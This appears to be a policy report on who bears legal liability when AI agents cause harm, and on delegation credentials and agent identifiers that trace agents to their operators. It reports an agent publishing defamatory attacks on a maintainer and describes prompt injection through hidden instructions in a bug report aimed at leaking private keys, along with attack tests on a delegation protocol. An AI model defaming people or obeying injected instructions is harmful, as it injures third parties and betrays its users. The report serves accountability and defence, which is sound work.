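The wholesaler in the keyboard example chose to take orders from strangers' machines, but people whom an agent injures have often had no dealings with its operator, so contract law does little to help them. They rely on tort law, which makes people pay for certain wrongs, such as careless injury or defamation. A tort claim usually depends on a person having done something wrong, and an operator who was asleep when the agent acted may argue that the agent caused the harm.

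### California's ban on blaming the agent

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which includes an agent's operator, the developer of its model and the maker of the agent software. It probably doesn't apply to a platform that only hosts the agent's account.

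AB 316 gives nobody a new right to sue. Suppose an agent deletes a stranger's files while fixing a bug. The stranger must still prove a recognised wrong, such as carelessness, and the operator can still argue that:

- something else destroyed the files (causation);
- no reasonable person would have expected a bug-fixing agent to touch them (foreseeability);
- someone else, such as the model developer, should bear part of the blame (comparative fault).

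The foreseeability argument could partly restore the excuse that the agent acted by itself. Operators can't use that excuse directly, but they can argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do what it did. The evidence for the two claims may be nearly identical, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried instead that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how the AI system behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) also notes that no defendant was known to have won by blaming the AI. The main benefit of barring that argument is therefore that plaintiffs no longer have to spend money defeating it.

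### A defamatory post that nobody reviewed

Suppose a freelance programmer in California gives an agent a blog and tells it to write about its open-source work. The programmer never reads the posts. When a maintainer rejects one of the agent's patches, the agent falsely writes that the maintainer took money from a rival company to block it. One of the maintainer's clients believes the post and cancels a $20,000 contract.

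The maintainer might first consider suing for negligence. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The programmer can be negligent without having intended any harm or known about the post, if a reasonable person would have taken more care.

How much care is reasonable for an agent that publishes constantly? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test that is still well known. Skipping a precaution is careless if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

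*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose one post in 10,000 defames someone and costs them $20,000, so the expected harm is $2 a post. If reading a post takes $5 worth of the programmer's time, then by Hand's test it isn't careless to leave most posts unread. But if only one post in 50 names a person, and all the risk is in those posts, the expected harm from each of them is $100, and the programmer should have made the agent hold them for approval. These numbers are invented, and juries rarely do such sums, but the example suggests that negligence law may require selective review where it would not require a person to read everything.

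Official guidance could also influence what a court considers reasonable. Baker McKenzie reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend keeping agents under human oversight, logging their activity and giving them only the access they need, so an operator who did none of this would look careless.

A negligence claim over the blog post would still be weak. American courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and they generally expect a claim over damaged reputation to meet the requirements of defamation. A negligence claim would be much stronger if the agent had wiped the maintainer's laptop.

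Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms an identifiable person's reputation. The bribery accusation meets that definition. Much of the abuse in the attack on Scott Shambaugh probably doesn't, because insults and opinions mostly aren't defamatory, but the invented details might.

Someone must also have published the statement. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a negligent act that communicates a statement to others counts as publication. Giving an unsupervised agent a public blog may well be such an act, though the programmer will say that the agent published the statement.

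The degree of fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. A private person usually has to show only that the defendant was negligent about whether the statement was true. The programmer checked nothing, so the claim of negligence is fairly strong. The cancelled contract is evidence of actual loss.

A public figure suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never saw the agent's post had no doubts about it, so the claim against them is weak. This is unfortunate, because an operator who reads a draft, doubts it and publishes it anyway faces more legal risk than one who never looks. Courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, but the plaintiff would need to show that the operator suspected the post might be false and chose not to check.

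It is unclear which standard would apply to the maintainer. Someone prominent in a public dispute about a project can count as a public figure for that dispute, but being the target of a defamatory post isn't enough.

The maintainer may have a stronger case after sending the programmer proof that the accusation is false. Under the Restatement, people are liable if they know about a defamatory statement on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. The older cases involve things like writing on a wall, but a court might extend the rule to a blog. The programmer could reply that later knowledge doesn't matter, because courts generally treat an online post as published once, when it first appears.

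### Employers and makers

If the programmer ran the agent as part of a job at a software company, the maintainer could also sue the company, which might have more money to pay damages. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. The maintainer would still have to prove that the programmer committed a wrong, including any state of mind that the wrong requires.

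Treating the agent as the employee doesn't work so well. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only when the employee has committed a tort. Software owes no legal duties, so strictly speaking it can't commit one. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would be liable. LawAI worries that this would overlook important differences between people and AI systems, and prefers to give agents actual legal duties. But someone would still have to decide what it means for an agent to "know" that an accusation is false. It seems simpler to ask whether the people who deployed the agent were careless.

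Product liability claims are aimed at makers. The plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but the maker's intentions don't matter. A maker can be liable for some defects despite taking every care, although American claims about design and warnings often depend on what was reasonable.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes courts beginning to apply product liability rules to AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. The article also notes that a system may keep changing after release, which makes it hard to identify the design allegedly at fault. This is a particular problem for agents like MJ Rathbun that can edit their own instructions.

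A product liability claim over the blog post is weak because such claims mainly compensate physical injury and property damage. Suing the model developer for defamation would also be difficult. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Readers of an agent's blog may see no such warning, so the maintainer has a better argument on that point but would still have to show that the developer was at fault.

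Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, probably protects the company hosting the blog, because it generally shields hosts from liability for what others post. The maintainer's best option is therefore to sue the operator, if the maintainer can find them.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case of a business being held responsible for what its software told a customer is Canadian. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for travelling to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount after booking. Another page on the same website said they couldn't, and the airline refused to give him the discount.

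In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. As the tribunal understood it, the airline had argued that the chatbot that gave the false information was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Thompson (2024) gives the damages as C$650.88 in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

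The ruling is narrow. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, traces the airline's duty of care to its commercial relationship with Moffatt and adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

That relationship is important because Moffatt lost only money, and a stranger usually can't recover a purely financial loss in negligence. A company whose agent misinforms customers on its own website should expect to lose a similar case. The maintainer was nobody's customer and didn't rely on anything the agent said, so *Moffatt* is little help except as an example of a tribunal rejecting the excuse that AB 316 now bars.

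### The new European product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into their own laws. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that left it uncertain whether software counted as a product.

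A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took every care. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may restrict or remove that defence.

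The injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the damage. For an AI agent, this could require expert evidence that only the developer has. The directive allows courts to order the developer to disclose that evidence, and to presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if these are excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

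A developer can be liable even when an outsider helps cause the harm. When an agent follows instructions that a stranger hid on a web page, the developer remains fully liable for the resulting damage if the agent's vulnerability made it defective.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. If an agent deletes someone's family photos, that person can recover the cost of restoring them, but a company whose database it wipes gets nothing. The directive does not cover damage to reputation. The maintainer could perhaps claim if the post caused medically recognised psychological harm, but would have to argue that the defect was in the agent, because the directive does not treat information as a product.

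The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository or contributing to a project doesn't by itself make someone a manufacturer. If a company puts a volunteer's library into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the library. The exemption applies whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so companies that use open-source libraries have a reason to check whether anyone has reviewed the agent-written parts.

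Free agent software could also be exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but the model behind it is often a paid service, which would count as a product.

The directive mostly doesn't cover ordinary operators. A business that substantially modifies an agent and then puts it to use can count as its manufacturer, but someone who only gives it tasks does not. Claims against operators depend largely on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, amid renewed calls for AI liability rules.

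### Proposals in the United States

Members of Congress have been moving towards developer liability. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

In December, two Democrats and a Republican released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

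The word "unintended" could be hard to apply. If an agent defames someone unprompted, the developer might have to pay, but if its operator secretly ordered the post, someone intended it. The victim may be unable to tell which happened, as in the matplotlib case.

Another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, covers the liability of developers and deployers (roughly, businesses that use AI products) in separate sections. National Law Review lists four possible grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. Deployers could be liable if they substantially altered or misused the system.

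### Operator, developer or both?

The operator chose the task and could have prevented many of the likely harms with little effort. The freelance programmer, for example, needed only to read one blog post. As with contracts, making operators pay for harm gives them a reason to check.

The main difficulty with making operators pay is that they can't properly test or repair the model. If it behaves well for 10,000 posts and then makes up a bribery allegation, even a careful operator may have had no warning. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies in this position. Some operators also don't have the money to pay for the harm.

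A model developer can fix a fault once for every user, knows most about how it tested the model, and is usually easy to find. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, compares frontier AI development with blasting and storing explosives, activities for which American law already imposes strict liability. Its model bill would make developers pay without proof of a defect and would exempt operators. But the bill covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, so it would not cover the maintainer's lost contract.

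Extending strict developer liability to ordinary harms would be harder to justify. The developer doesn't choose the agent's task and may not see its instructions, let alone what it publishes. If the developer always paid, operators would have less reason to supervise their agents. Developers might respond by refusing useful but risky customers, though a developer that had released its model for anyone to download couldn't do so.

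Lawmakers could instead make both liable. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow courts to hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. If a court found the freelance programmer 70% responsible for the maintainer's $20,000 loss and the model developer 30%, the maintainer could collect all $20,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover $14,000 from the programmer.

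One objection is that a developer with a 30% share would often end up paying everything, because the programmer is anonymous or broke. But if each paid only their own share, the maintainer, who did nothing wrong, would receive $6,000 and absorb the other $14,000.

Joint liability seems better where the developer was at fault, for example because it knew that the model tended to invent accusations and released it anyway. If the model worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect and the operator didn't check its work, the operator alone should pay. This would still leave some victims with nothing. But where both are liable, developers would have a financial reason to know who their customers are, since a developer can recover the operator's share only from someone it can identify.

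## Credentials that record who delegated authority to an agent

To hold an operator responsible for an agent's mistake, people have to trace the mistake to the operator. This is difficult when the agent works through its owner's account, as many do. Suppose Alice gives a coding agent her login for a code host, a website that stores software projects. The agent changes some code, and the host's log shows only that Alice's account made the change. If Alice later says that the agent acted without her knowledge, nobody can tell from the log whether that is true or she made the change herself.

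*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead. South led the paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. With delegation, the agent would have its own identity and present a delegation credential, a signed digital record of who authorised it, for what and until when. The host could then log both names, and Alice could give the agent fewer powers than she has.

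### Two names in one token

For years, people have given ordinary software delegated access to their accounts. When someone wants a calendar app to read their flight bookings, they log in to the airline's site and approve the app's request. The app receives an access token, a piece of data that shows the airline what the app may do, and never sees the password. OAuth 2.0 is the most widely used standard for this.

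For an agent acting on a user's behalf, South recommends a token that identifies the two separately. Alice's coding agent might hold this one:

```
{
  "iss": "example-login-service",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "aud": "example-code-host",
  "scope": "parser:read parser:write",
  "iat": 1796508000,
  "exp": 1796508900
}
```

- `iss` (issuer) is the authorization server, the service that checked Alice's login and issued the token.
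- `sub` (subject) is the user who delegated authority.
- `act` (actor) is the agent acting for her.
- `aud` (audience) is the service that should accept the token.
- `scope` lists the agent's permissions. This agent may read and change the code of one project, a parser.
- `iat` (issued at) and `exp` (expires) are times in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts 15 minutes.

The server signs the whole token, so an agent that adds a permission or replaces Alice's name makes the signature invalid.

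*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard that predates today's agents, defined the `act` field. But developers don't yet use it consistently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing standards have no common way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token.

A token also helps only if the agent uses it. Some agents operate a web browser as a person would, clicking buttons on pages where the user is logged in. South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. An operator who wants to hide an agent can therefore give it a password instead of a token.

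### A chain from Alice to a testing agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and a single `act` field doesn't show what each agent was allowed to do. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a signed record of every step. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it expires on 8 December 2026.

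Suppose Alice wants the coding agent to fix a crash in the parser, and the coding agent wants a separate testing agent to examine the code. Under the draft, the chain would work like this:

1. Alice logs in to the authorization server and allows the coding agent to read and change the parser. The server issues the token shown above.
2. The coding agent asks the server for a second token, which would let the testing agent read the parser but not change it.
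3. The server checks that the first token is valid and permits delegation, that the testing agent is genuine, and that the new permission falls within the old one. It may also ask Alice to approve. The draft recommends asking her when the agent is new to her, the operation is risky or the work crosses into another organisation.
4. The server issues the second token. Alice remains in the `sub` field and the testing agent goes into `act`. A new field, `delegation_chain`, records which agent delegated to which, and when. The server signs this record, and the coding agent should sign it too, so that a hacked server can't invent a delegation by itself.
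5. The testing agent presents its token to the code host and asks to read the parser.

At each step the new permissions must be a subset of the old ones:

{read, write} ⊇ {read}

An agent may pass on only the permissions it has. If the coding agent asks the server to let the testing agent delete the project, the server has to refuse, because the coding agent isn't allowed to delete it either.

Before the host lets the testing agent in, it checks several things:

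- The server's signatures on the token and on each record are valid.
- The steps join up, so that the agent that received authority at one step is the agent that passed it on at the next. The last recipient must match the `act` field and the agent making the request.
- The permissions never grew, and they cover what the agent is asking to do.
- The times are in order and the token has not expired.
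- Alice's original authorisation still stands, and nobody has revoked the identity of any agent in the chain.

Short lists of permissions are easy to compare, but some systems express permissions as small programs, such as "allow changes to files under 100 lines unless they affect the login page". Proving that one such program is narrower than another may be impossible in practice, so the draft lets the host rely on the server's signature instead.

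The draft recommends that tokens last 5 to 15 minutes, although its sample token lasts 45. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it doesn't make Alice supervise the agent more often, because software can renew tokens without her involvement.

If Alice withdraws her authorisation, every token derived from it becomes invalid. If the coding agent withdraws only its delegation to the testing agent, it keeps its own access, while the testing agent and any agents further down the chain lose theirs. To stop accepting revoked tokens, the host can check with the server each time a token is used, subscribe to revocation notices, or wait for tokens to expire. If a token lasts 10 minutes and Alice revokes it after two, a host that relies only on expiry will accept it for another eight.

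Software can take many actions in eight minutes. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. South calls revocation "largely unsolved", especially in systems where agents can create narrower tokens without contacting a server. One suggestion is to limit how many operations a token allows, so that a late revocation does less damage.

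After the job, the log can show that Alice authorised the coding agent, that the coding agent delegated reading to the testing agent, and when the testing agent reached the host. The draft also has optional fields for the text Alice saw on the approval screen, the button she clicked and the time. These would be useful evidence if she later denied agreeing.

This record reduces Alice's privacy, because every organisation along the chain may learn who she is and which agents act for her. The server could give each organisation a different pseudonym for Alice, but an injured person could then find her only through the server.

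### What people have built and tested

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed an earlier design with three tokens. The first identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third delegates authority from the user to the agent. The user signs the third token, whereas in ordinary OAuth the server signs everything. The third token can also include an address where hosts report what the agent did. The paper's main text reports no tests of the design.

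South and colleagues also describe how Alice would set the limits. She might write, "work on projectAlpha, but stay out of the financial folders". An AI model would turn this into a precise list of folders, Alice would check the list, and conventional software would enforce it. If the agent then misunderstood her or was tricked, the software would still keep it out of the wrong folders. But Alice might miss a mistake in the list, especially if the list is long.

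They compare such a credential to the security procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. In the keyboard example, the parties could have agreed on a procedure in which the wholesaler checked a credential that limited the agent to 10 keyboards.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) went further and presented a working system, the Agent Identity Protocol. Its tokens don't have to go back to a server at each step. The person or system that starts the work signs a first block containing the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds its own signed block, which must state a purpose and can narrow these limits but not widen them. The last agent can add a block recording the cost and a fingerprint of the result, but by default nobody else verifies what it reports.

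The protocol adds very little delay. In Prakash's implementations, checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. In ten runs with a real language model, where one agent delegated a task to another, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%. Speed is therefore not a good reason to omit delegation records.

Prakash also attacked the system 600 times, using six kinds of attack 100 times each, and it rejected every attempt. The repeats add little evidence, because a check that stops an attack once will nearly always stop it again. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, and only the new protocol stopped the other two. In one of those two, an agent left the statement of purpose blank, but an agent could pass that check by writing "testing".

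Prakash is frank about the remaining weaknesses:

- The tokens are called "invocation-bound", which suggests that each one works for a single call. In fact, a thief can reuse a stolen token until it expires, unless the connection has other protection.
- The spending limit applies to each token separately. An agent with a 50-cent limit could give ten other agents 50 cents each, and the tokens alone would not stop them from spending $5 in total. The software running the agents has to keep count.
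- The first version relies on short lifetimes and has no working system for revoking tokens.
- All the tests ran on one computer, and Prakash has not deployed the protocol with real users.

Other researchers propose replacing the central login service with decentralised identifiers, which people or agents can create themselves and prove they control with a private key. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) explains how the public record for such an identifier can list deputies and so show which person owns an agent. In *AgentDID* (2026), whoever controls the agent registers its identifier, and separate organisations sign statements about its model and tools.

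In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) combine identifiers of this kind with a delegation that ties an agent's actions to a human owner for a limited time. They present a formal model and prove three theorems about it, covering tampering, impersonation and the enforcement of time limits. The proofs depend on assumptions, including that an attacker can register valid identifiers at almost no cost. This assumption seems realistic, and it means that a valid identifier is weak evidence that its owner is trustworthy.

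Google's Agent Payments Protocol is narrower but comes closer to recording what the user wanted. South describes its two signed records, called mandates. The Intent Mandate contains the user's instruction, such as "buy 10 keyboards for under $500". After the agent fills a shopping cart, the user reviews it and signs a Cart Mandate for that exact purchase.

Users can also authorise a purchase in advance. The agent may then create the Cart Mandate itself if the cart exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. This works only if the user thought of the right conditions. An instruction to buy "keyboards under $50 each" would allow the agent to buy 1,000 of them. South explains how the mandates work but gives no test results.

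In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter version from their company, ChainIT. Its final credential authorizes a single payment. The system computes a fingerprint from the amount, the recipient and other details, so changing any of them after approval makes the credential useless. It also sets the money aside before issuing the credential so that two simultaneous requests can't spend the same budget, which would fix the problem of the ten agents with 50 cents each.

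### Did Alice review the work?

A delegation credential usually can't show whether the person who delegated the work reviewed it, because the server issues the credential before the work exists. For example, if Alice authorizes a coding agent to change a parser, the token shows that she allowed the change, but not whether she looked at it.

A delegation credential shows whether an agent did the work and what the agent was allowed to do, which a sign-off under the Developer Certificate of Origin does not. The credential doesn't certify anything about a particular patch, so a project could reasonably also ask for a sign-off, in which a contributor certifies the right to submit that patch.

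Alice could review and sign the finished patch, as a shopper signs the finished cart under the Cart Mandate. But anyone can check a cart in a few seconds, while a 400-line patch might take an hour. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who face too many requests approve them without reading. If Alice's agents ask her to approve 50 patches in one morning, her signatures won't show that she read them.

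### Did the agent do what Alice wanted?

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something its operator never wanted. Prakash excludes this kind of misuse from what the Agent Identity Protocol is meant to prevent. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, gave the agent a blog and told it to answer comments by itself. A credential for posting to that blog would have covered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, so the attack would have passed every check.

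Completing a task also doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent can finish its task by a route the user never authorised. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records could process them on the user's computer or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company. Approvals can also go out of date, for instance if the report's recipient changes while the message is waiting to be sent.

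Several proposals tie an agent's permissions to a stated intention. South describes the simplest version, in which the user approves a goal such as "Book my travel for the upcoming conference" and the system turns it into narrow permissions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a token field that states the purpose of a delegation. The most ambitious version is *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation filed with the US standards agency NIST. It would let an agent keep the same identity for years, but the agent's authority would last for only one task and come from what a human declared the task to be.

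The filing's main claim is about prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in text that an agent will read. It reports near-perfect resistance on standard benchmarks. The idea is to make the hidden instructions harmless, rather than detect them, by ensuring that reading something cannot give the agent new permissions.

Suppose Alice gives an agent the task, "Fix the crash that happens when the parser reads an empty file." The system lets the agent read the project, change the parser, run the tests and open one pull request.

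Suppose a bug report contains hidden instructions for the agent to send Alice's private keys to a stranger's website. Even if the agent is fooled, the attack fails because the agent has no permission to contact the website. But if the instructions are to paste the keys into the pull request, and the agent can read the keys, it has every permission it needs. Stopping that requires controls on where information may go, which Zhou and Zhang treat as a different family of protections.

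Suppose nobody attacks the agent, but it stops the crash by making the parser silently skip empty files, when Alice wanted an error message. The agent acted within its permissions, and the patch fits the words she used. She would discover the mismatch only by reading the patch or when the parser skipped a file she needed.

The sample token in Liu and colleagues' draft happens to show that the system can also go wrong when it turns words into permissions. The user, Alice, approved a screen saying "Allow shopping assistant to manage cart". The first agent then delegated authority over inventory as well as the cart because, according to the log, someone or something had interpreted her words that way. Each later step narrowed the permissions correctly, but the rule against widening them does not apply when Alice's words are first turned into permissions.

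Vague intentions are an even harder problem. Lamb's example of a harmful prompt, "find and fix bugs in open source projects", would justify permission to send patches to thousands of strangers. A system could require more specific intentions, but agents often discover what they need as they work. If the parser's bug turned out to be in another project, the agent would have to wake Alice or give up, so users who dislike being woken will declare broader intentions.

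Binding an agent's permissions to the user's stated intention can stop it from doing things the task clearly doesn't require, but not from doing the task badly or in a way the user would have hated. If something went wrong, an investigator could still compare the recorded intention with what the agent did, but would have to read the work to do so.

### Is Alice a real person who can be reached?

In the sample token, "alice" is just a label that the authorization server chose. If her employer runs the server, the company knows who she is and can call her. A public login service may know only an email address, which South and colleagues accept as a possible link to a user. Some agent systems let any program register itself automatically, and South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no accountable party behind them.

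An operator can also avoid outside login services, because the Agent Identity Protocol accepts identifiers that consist only of a public key, which anyone can create instantly. Prakash intended these identifiers for short-lived helper agents. A stranger can't identify the person behind an agent from such a key alone. MJ Rathbun's operator could have signed a valid chain of delegations under an invented name, and Shambaugh would have learned that somebody had authorised the agent but not whom to contact.

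A host can protect itself by accepting credentials only from servers that check who their users are. This is practical for two companies that do business regularly, but much less practical for a volunteer project that takes patches from anyone. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal would require proof that each agent belongs to a real and unique person, while keeping that person's details hidden. A maintainer would then know that a human had authorised the agent, but could get an answer from that person only with help from someone able to identify them.

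## Agent identifiers, registries and proof that a human stands behind an agent

An agent identifier is a lasting label for an AI agent, or for one running copy of it, that leads to information about who is responsible. It would do a similar job to the number on an aircraft's tail. Anyone who sees an aircraft flying dangerously low can report that number, and the authorities can look up whose aircraft it is. A delegation credential mainly helps a service decide whether to let an agent in, while an identifier would also help a stranger find out where to send a complaint afterwards.

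### What an identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, meaning a running copy that a particular user has started, roughly equivalent to one chat session. Thousands of people may use the same model, and a stranger's hidden instructions may hijack only one copy. With an ID for that copy, a website could block it and leave the others alone.

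Suppose the programmer in the overnight bug fix used an agent that runs on a company's servers, and the company gave it the ID `buildbot-4:7f29`. The first half is the same for every copy of the system, and the second half belongs to this copy. The ID would also contain or link to other information. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the company start with:

- a system card, which is the developer's public description of the system and its test results;
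- a database of incidents involving the system;
- the IDs of any copy that created this one, and of any copies it created.

If the patch starts corrupting files three months later, the maintainer can look up the ID, see which company ran the agent and report the problem. The company can then find the programmer's account and stop the agent if it is still running. The ID doesn't have to include the programmer's name. Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to attach a user's identity only when the stakes are high, and even then the company could show it only to the authorities.

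The links between copies are for agents that delegate. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates others at several companies to make the calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so IDs might only save time in this case.

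IDs must also be hard to fake, or they will lead to false accusations. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and claim a reputable company issued it, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures prevent the first two attacks fairly well, but the third is harder to stop. Chan and colleagues suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each thing the agent produces, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy. They think nobody can enforce a rule of one ID per running copy without tying the ID to specific hardware.

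The scheme would also have worked badly for MJ Rathbun. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company can't detect when a user combines several hosted models into a system of their own, and MJ Rathbun, which used models from several providers, was such a system. Each provider could have issued an ID for its own part of the work, but none of those IDs would have belonged to the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

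### Why anyone would carry one

An operator gains little from making their agent traceable, so the pressure has to come from others. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. Websites could limit how quickly agents without IDs make requests, and big companies could refuse to deal with those agents. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, gradually became normal in a similar way. Browsers began warning people about sites that didn't use it, though no central authority enforced it.

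Chan and colleagues recommend experimenting with IDs first where agents can do the most harm, such as making payments or contacting people, and still letting agents without IDs use services in the meantime.

Some of these incentives have weakened since 2024, when agents were poor at using ordinary web pages. Chan and colleagues therefore expected many agents to rely on plugins, special connections through which a service could demand an ID. Agents that log in and click through a website as their user can now avoid such demands, as well as delegation tokens.

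*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a follow-up, left several questions open, including where to require IDs, when they should be traceable to the user and whether there should be a registry. Companies have meanwhile built some of this infrastructure. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that websites can check that the requests came from it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a system for verifying such signatures. However, a website can't tell from the signature alone which of OpenAI's customers gave the instructions.

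### NIST's project and the agents it leaves out

The US standards agency NIST is starting with agents inside organisations, where the problem is easier. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercially available products, published a concept paper for a possible project in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public questions such as these:

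- What information does an agent's identity need, and should the identity be permanent or change with each task?
- How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's cryptographic keys?
- How can it give an agent as little access as possible when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need?
- How can it tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, so that the person can't later deny giving it?
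- How can it make sure that agents keep logs nobody can secretly alter?

The center wants to reuse existing standards where it can. OAuth would manage permissions, and OpenID Connect, which builds on it, would handle logins. SPIFFE would give each running program its own cryptographic identity. SCIM, which companies use to create and delete staff accounts automatically, could manage agents' accounts the same way. The paper also lists the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, and Next Generation Access Control, a standard for detailed access rules.

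The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing for a talk by one of the paper's authors. The center has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, as its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, explains. (The page now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI".)

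NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, by Fisher and Galluzzo, discusses some of the topics raised in the comments. Like South, they want agents to stop using people's logins. Each agent would instead have its own identifier, bound to the user or system that operates it. Companies made similar requests when NIST separately asked for advice on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that wanted agents to have verifiable identities. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents.

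All of this could help a bank find out which employee's agent opened a customer's file, because the bank knows its staff, creates the agents' accounts and can delete them. Nobody has this kind of control over a hobbyist's agent on the open internet. The hobbyist installs the software at home, signs up for accounts under any name and sends work to strangers. Booth and colleagues leave "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the first phase, although they may cover public-facing and individual agents later.

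This seems a sensible place for NIST to start, but it means the project won't help a maintainer in Shambaugh's position any time soon. Beaudet and Rufrano report that the Digital Chamber, an industry group, asked NIST in its response to include consumer and government agents too. Fisher and Galluzzo agree that consumer agents are harder, because a company has almost no control over their identities. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on ways to bind an agent's login to a person, but they describe this work as early-stage.

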